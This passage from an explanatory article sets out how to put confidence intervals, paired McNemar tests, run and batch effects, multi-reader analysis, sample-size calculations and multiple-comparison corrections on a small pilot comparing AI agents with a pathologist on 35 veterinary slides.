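| Pathologist, A | 30 | 70.6% to 93.7% |
| Pathologist, B | 31 | 74.0% to 95.5% |

Fifty cases narrow the intervals only a little. A score of 15 out of 50, or 30%, has an interval of 19.1% to 43.8%.

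These intervals describe performance on similar cases. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, calls this "generalized accuracy" and distinguishes it from "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the test's fixed set of questions. As a description of how ChatGPT did on the pilot's 35 slides, its result of 2 of 35 has no uncertainty from the choice of slides. The interval is needed to estimate how it would do on other slides, and it applies only if they resemble the pilot's characteristic teaching cases.

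An agent that scores zero may still have some ability. With a true accuracy of 8.2%, it would fail all 35 cases about one time in 20, since 0.918³⁵ is 0.05. This one-sided 95% upper bound is roughly 3/*n* for a test of *n* cases. The same reasoning applies to other events that never occurred in a test. The pilot's agents never declined to give a diagnosis, but that result is compatible with an agent that abstains on 8% of similar cases. Showing that an event occurs in fewer than 1% of cases takes about 300 cases without one.

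### The dispute over error bars

The standard interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, argue against using the theorem for small AI evaluations. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they knew, then counted how often each kind of interval contained that accuracy. The standard 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests.

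Wilson intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every sample size, as did intervals from a Bayesian method that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely and updates from the results. For 2 correct answers out of 35, the Bayesian interval is 1.8% to 18.7%, almost the same as Wilson's. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also found in separate simulations that, with fewer than 50 cases, the standard interval was often less likely to contain the true accuracy than it should be, while Wilson's remained reliable.

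Bowyer and colleagues criticise the approach in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem. The disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest, because Miller assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that the standard method usually works when its assumptions hold. But they argue that it is hard to tell in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large tests. That seems a sufficient reason to use Wilson's interval for 35 cases.

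A later reply, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), also found the usual methods unreliable in small tests. But in its simulations of paired results, where two readers answer the same questions, an interval devised by the statisticians Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and produced fewer false positives than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method. Both papers advise against the common bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed cases, because its intervals were usually too narrow.

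### Comparing two readers on the same slides

ChatGPT and the pathologist read the same slides, so comparing their separate intervals wastes information. A paired comparison counts only the discordant cases, which one reader got right and the other got wrong. If the two readers were equally accurate, each would have a 50% chance of being the one who was right in any discordant case.

The exact McNemar test calculates the *p*-value, which is the probability that fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. If seven cases favour one reader and none favours the other, the *p*-value is 2 × 0.5⁷, or 0.016. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when the *p*-value is below 0.05.

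Aubreville and colleagues report only totals, so readers can't count the discordant cases, but the totals do limit how many there could be. In condition B, ChatGPT got ten cases right and Surfer got three. ChatGPT may have solved all, some or none of Surfer's three, so between seven and thirteen cases were discordant.

| Surfer's correct cases that ChatGPT missed | Only ChatGPT right | Only Surfer right | Exact *p*-value |
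|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 0.092 |

The ranking of the two agents is therefore unsettled, because the difference is significant in only two of the four possibilities. Arawjo recommends a less conservative version of the test, called mid-*p*, for 15 to 100 cases. It would give *p*-values from 0.008 to 0.057, which also fall on both sides of 0.05.

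The same method gives a range for the pilot's other comparisons.

| Comparison | Correct cases | Range of exact *p*-values |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist and ChatGPT, A | 30 and 2 | below 0.000001 |
| Pathologist and ChatGPT, B | 31 and 10 | 0.000001 to 0.0001 |
| ChatGPT, B and A | 10 and 2 | 0.008 to 0.039 |
| ChatGPT, C and B | 24 and 10 | 0.0001 to 0.024 |
| Surfer, B and A | 3 and 1 | 0.50 to 0.63 |
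| Pathologist, B and A | 31 and 30 | 1 |

The pathologist's lead over ChatGPT is far beyond chance whichever cases they had in common. ChatGPT's improvement from A to B is significant in every possible arrangement, but only narrowly in the least favourable one.

Bonett and Price's interval gives a range for the size of a gap, which a *p*-value does not. It adds one imaginary case to each kind of disagreement before calculating the difference. Under the least favourable arrangement, the interval for the 80-point accuracy gap in condition A is 57 to 95 points, and the interval for the 60-point gap in condition B is 34 to 80. Even the pilot's most secure finding is therefore imprecise, with an interval 46 points wide in condition B.

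### Runs and graders

All of these calculations allow for the choice of cases. The scores might also have been different if another pathologist had read the slides, the agents had been run again, or another grader had marked the answers.

Running an agent several times on each case reduces the effect of variation between runs, but it does not substitute for testing more cases. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. A third of the variance in its scores then comes from differences between questions, and two-thirds from the model's inconsistency on the same question. On 35 cases, the standard error would be 8.5 percentage points with one run per case and 6.3 with three.

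Treating the 105 answers from three runs as 105 separate cases would give a standard error of 4.9 points. Reaching that precision with the same 35 cases would take an unlimited number of runs, so the mistake would greatly overstate the precision of three runs. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tested how language models reason in games, found that intervals became a median of 4.1 times wider once the analysis allowed for related trials.

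D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, make a similar point about agents that operate software. They recommend resampling tasks as well as runs, because resampling only the runs misses the variation between tasks. They also object to counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. With three independent attempts per task, an agent with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would solve 66% of tasks by that rule, but someone who asked it for a diagnosis once would get the right answer only 30% of the time.

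Even within a single run, answers can be related. The pilot's agents worked in batches of three slides, which makes 12 batches. If an agent confused the slides or ran short of context, it could have failed several cases in a batch for the same reason. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the batch size and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same batch. With a correlation of 0.3, the 35 cases would be about as informative as 22 independent ones, and ChatGPT's interval in condition B would widen from 16–45% to about 14–50%. The actual correlation is unknown. Correlation within batches would also affect the McNemar tests, which assume independent cases, so the evidence that ChatGPT improved from A to B is weaker than the *p*-values indicate.

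Grading errors are harder to detect because they can shift a whole set of scores in one direction. Arawjo shows how this can produce a false finding with AI graders. Six models graded student essays on four topics, and their average grades showed "substantial agreement" with human raters' grades. But the AI grades differed significantly between topics (*p* = 0.0002), while grades from trained human raters did not (*p* = 0.47). The AI graders had been slightly too generous on one topic and too harsh on another.

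The pilot's grader was a pathologist, but good overall agreement with a colleague would not rule out a bias for or against the agents. Having a second person grade a random sample blind would show how often the graders disagree and whether the disagreements favour one side.

### Why one reader cannot represent a profession

If specialists' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the true accuracy of one specialist picked at random estimates the profession's average with a standard error of 8 points. The average of four specialists' true accuracies has a standard error of 8/√4, or 4 points. The 8-point standard deviation is an assumption. The 11 veterinary radiologists' scores spanned nearly nine points from lowest to highest, which suggests a standard deviation closer to three points for their task.

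Testing one pathologist on thousands of slides would measure that pathologist very precisely without showing how much colleagues differ. Researchers who want to generalise to other specialists as well as other cases use multi-reader multi-case analysis. In its simplest design, every reader reads every case. The analysis then separates three kinds of variation:

- differences in overall ability between readers
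- differences in difficulty between cases, which affect all readers
- differences in how individual readers cope with particular cases, including their inconsistency from one reading to the next.

If the variances of these three parts are *V*₁, *V*₂ and *V*₃, the variance of the average human score is *V*₁/*R* + *V*₂/*N* + *V*₃/(*RN*), where *R* is the number of readers and *N* is the number of cases. Adding cases shrinks the last two terms but not the first.

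The table applies this to specialists with an average accuracy of 88.6% and a standard deviation of 8 points, assuming the rest of the variance divides equally between *V*₂ and *V*₃.

| Readers | Cases | Standard error of the human average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 9.5 points |
| 1 | 350 | 8.2 points |
| 4 | 35 | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 35 | 4.6 points |
| 4 | 350 | 4.2 points |

Under these assumptions, adding three pathologists would improve the human baseline more than adding 315 slides, and would require fewer readings in total (140 instead of 350). More slides would still be worthwhile for measuring the agent, since its score depends on the same cases.

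The analysis can also compare an agent with the human average. For each case, researchers subtract the agent's result from the readers' average, then estimate how much the mean difference would vary with other cases and other readers. The agent is one fixed system, so it has no variation between readers, but its results may vary between runs.

*DALPHIN* had only one expert per case, so it can measure disagreement on the same slide among non-experts but not among experts.

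### How many cases a comparison needs

The number of cases a study needs depends mainly on how small a difference it should detect. It also depends on how often the two readers disagree, because a small lead is harder to detect among many disagreements. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means the test would detect a real difference of the chosen size in 80% of repeated studies.

For McNemar's test, the approximate number of cases is

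*n* = (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − *δ*²))² / *δ*²,

where *d* is the share of discordant cases and *δ* is the true difference in accuracy.

Gemini 3.0 Pro reportedly led radiology trainees by 6 points on 50 difficult cases. To detect a true difference of that size when 40% of cases are discordant (*d* = 0.40, *δ* = 0.06), a test would need (1.240 + 0.530)² / 0.0036, or about 870 cases. For a 50-point difference with 60% discordant cases, it would need 17 cases.

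| True difference | Discordant cases | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 40% | 870 |
| 10 points | 40% | 312 |
| 20 points | 40% | 77 |
| 30 points | 40% | 33 |
| 50 points | 60% | 17 |

The formula is rough for very small studies, so the exact test would need a few more than 17 cases in the last row. With 40% discordant cases, a study of 35 cases can reliably detect a difference of about 29 points, and a study of 50 can detect about 24. The pilot was therefore large enough to find the gap between its agents and a pathologist, but too small to compare two agents of similar ability.

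These numbers apply to two particular readers. A claim about specialists in general also requires testing enough specialists, because adding more slides can't make up for testing only one.

As with *DALPHIN*, a non-significant difference in a small study does not show that two readers are equal. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gives the same warning about its tests of ways to reduce bias in AI graders, which used 400 paired cases, compared with only 35 in the pilot.

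### Small groups and many comparisons

An agent's scores on individual organs or species are much more uncertain than its overall score. Four of the pilot's slides came from the spleen, and if an agent got two of them right, the interval around its score would run from 15% to 85%. The pilot included only one horse, so an agent's score for that species could only be 0% or 100%.

Arawjo's statistical software does not calculate intervals for fewer than 15 cases, and the pilot's largest organ group, skin, has only 13. *DALPHIN*, with 300 cases, treats its subspecialty results as exploratory and reports no *p*-values for them. The models it tested recognised skin well and soft tissue poorly, which is a good reason to test soft tissue again with more cases.

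Comparing many subgroups or features also makes false positives more likely. When there is no real difference, each test at the 5% level has up to a 5% chance of giving a significant result. The pilot compared 13 kinds of description between conditions A and B. If those 13 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive could reach 49%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/13, or 0.0038. ChatGPT's correct descriptions of invasion rose from 7 to 18, one of the largest gains. The *p*-value for that gain could be between 0.001 and 0.043, depending on how many slides went from right to wrong. It would be below 0.0038 only if no more than one slide did.

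Holm's correction is less severe. It multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and no adjusted value may be lower than the one before it. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) used it to compare models that match patients' descriptions of their symptoms to a medical specialty. Gemini was right and Grok wrong on 17 of 546 descriptions, and the reverse was true on six, which gave a *p*-value of 0.035. This was the second-smallest of four *p*-values, so Holm's correction multiplied it by three, and the difference was no longer significant. A reader who saw only this comparison would have drawn a different conclusion, so researchers should report every comparison they made and identify those they had planned.

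### What the pilot's low scores support

The pilot supports one firm conclusion, that on characteristic slides like these, ChatGPT and Surfer, as the researchers used them in 2025, were much less accurate than the pathologist who read the same slides. The gap was 21 to 29 cases, which is too large to be explained by the small number of cases or by any plausible disagreement about grading.

The size of the gap is much less certain. In condition B, the interval of 34 to 80 points applies to this pathologist. For a typical specialist, it widens to roughly 29 to 85 points if specialists' accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points. A report could reasonably say that the agent was "far behind", but "60 points behind pathologists" would imply more precision than the study supports. According to Executive Gov, draft NIST guidance also advises evaluators to report uncertainty and avoid applying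 results beyond what a test covers.

The totals don't establish which agent was better at reading slides or what caused the failures. A very small *p*-value can rule out chance, but it would be equally small whether the agent had misread the tissue or never opened the right part of the slide.

The scores also don't predict how later agents will perform. The interval around a score accounts for variation between cases but not between models, and a new version can improve by more than the interval's whole width. Hu and colleagues tested successive models on 301 cases that required judging whether a picture suited its purpose. Claude Opus 5 scored 19 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-5.2. Those gains may not carry over to tissue slides, but they are a reason not to assume that an agent from late 2026 would still get only 2 of the pilot's 35 cases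 right.

### What a pilot should publish

Most of the uncertainty about the pilot's comparisons comes from missing records that would fit in a small spreadsheet. The two agents gave 210 diagnoses across the three conditions, and the pathologist gave 70 across two, so the whole study would take 280 rows. Each row should contain:

- a case number, with the organ, species and reference diagnosis
- the reader, the prompt condition, and the batch and run if the reader was an agent
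- the diagnosis in the reader's own words
- each grader's mark, and whether the grader knew who had given the answer
- the date and the exact product or model version, where the company discloses it.

The researchers should also publish the full prompts, the rules for marking, and the comparisons they planned before seeing the results.

With such a table, other researchers could calculate exact *p*-values, account for batches, apply a different scoring rule, or add a new specialist's readings. Published results for individual questions are also useful beyond the original study. For example, Arawjo tested statistical methods partly on OpenEval, a collection of such results from large benchmarks.

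If Aubreville and colleagues reported how many cases only ChatGPT got right in condition B and how many only Surfer got right, readers could calculate a single *p*-value instead of the range from 0.016 to 0.092.
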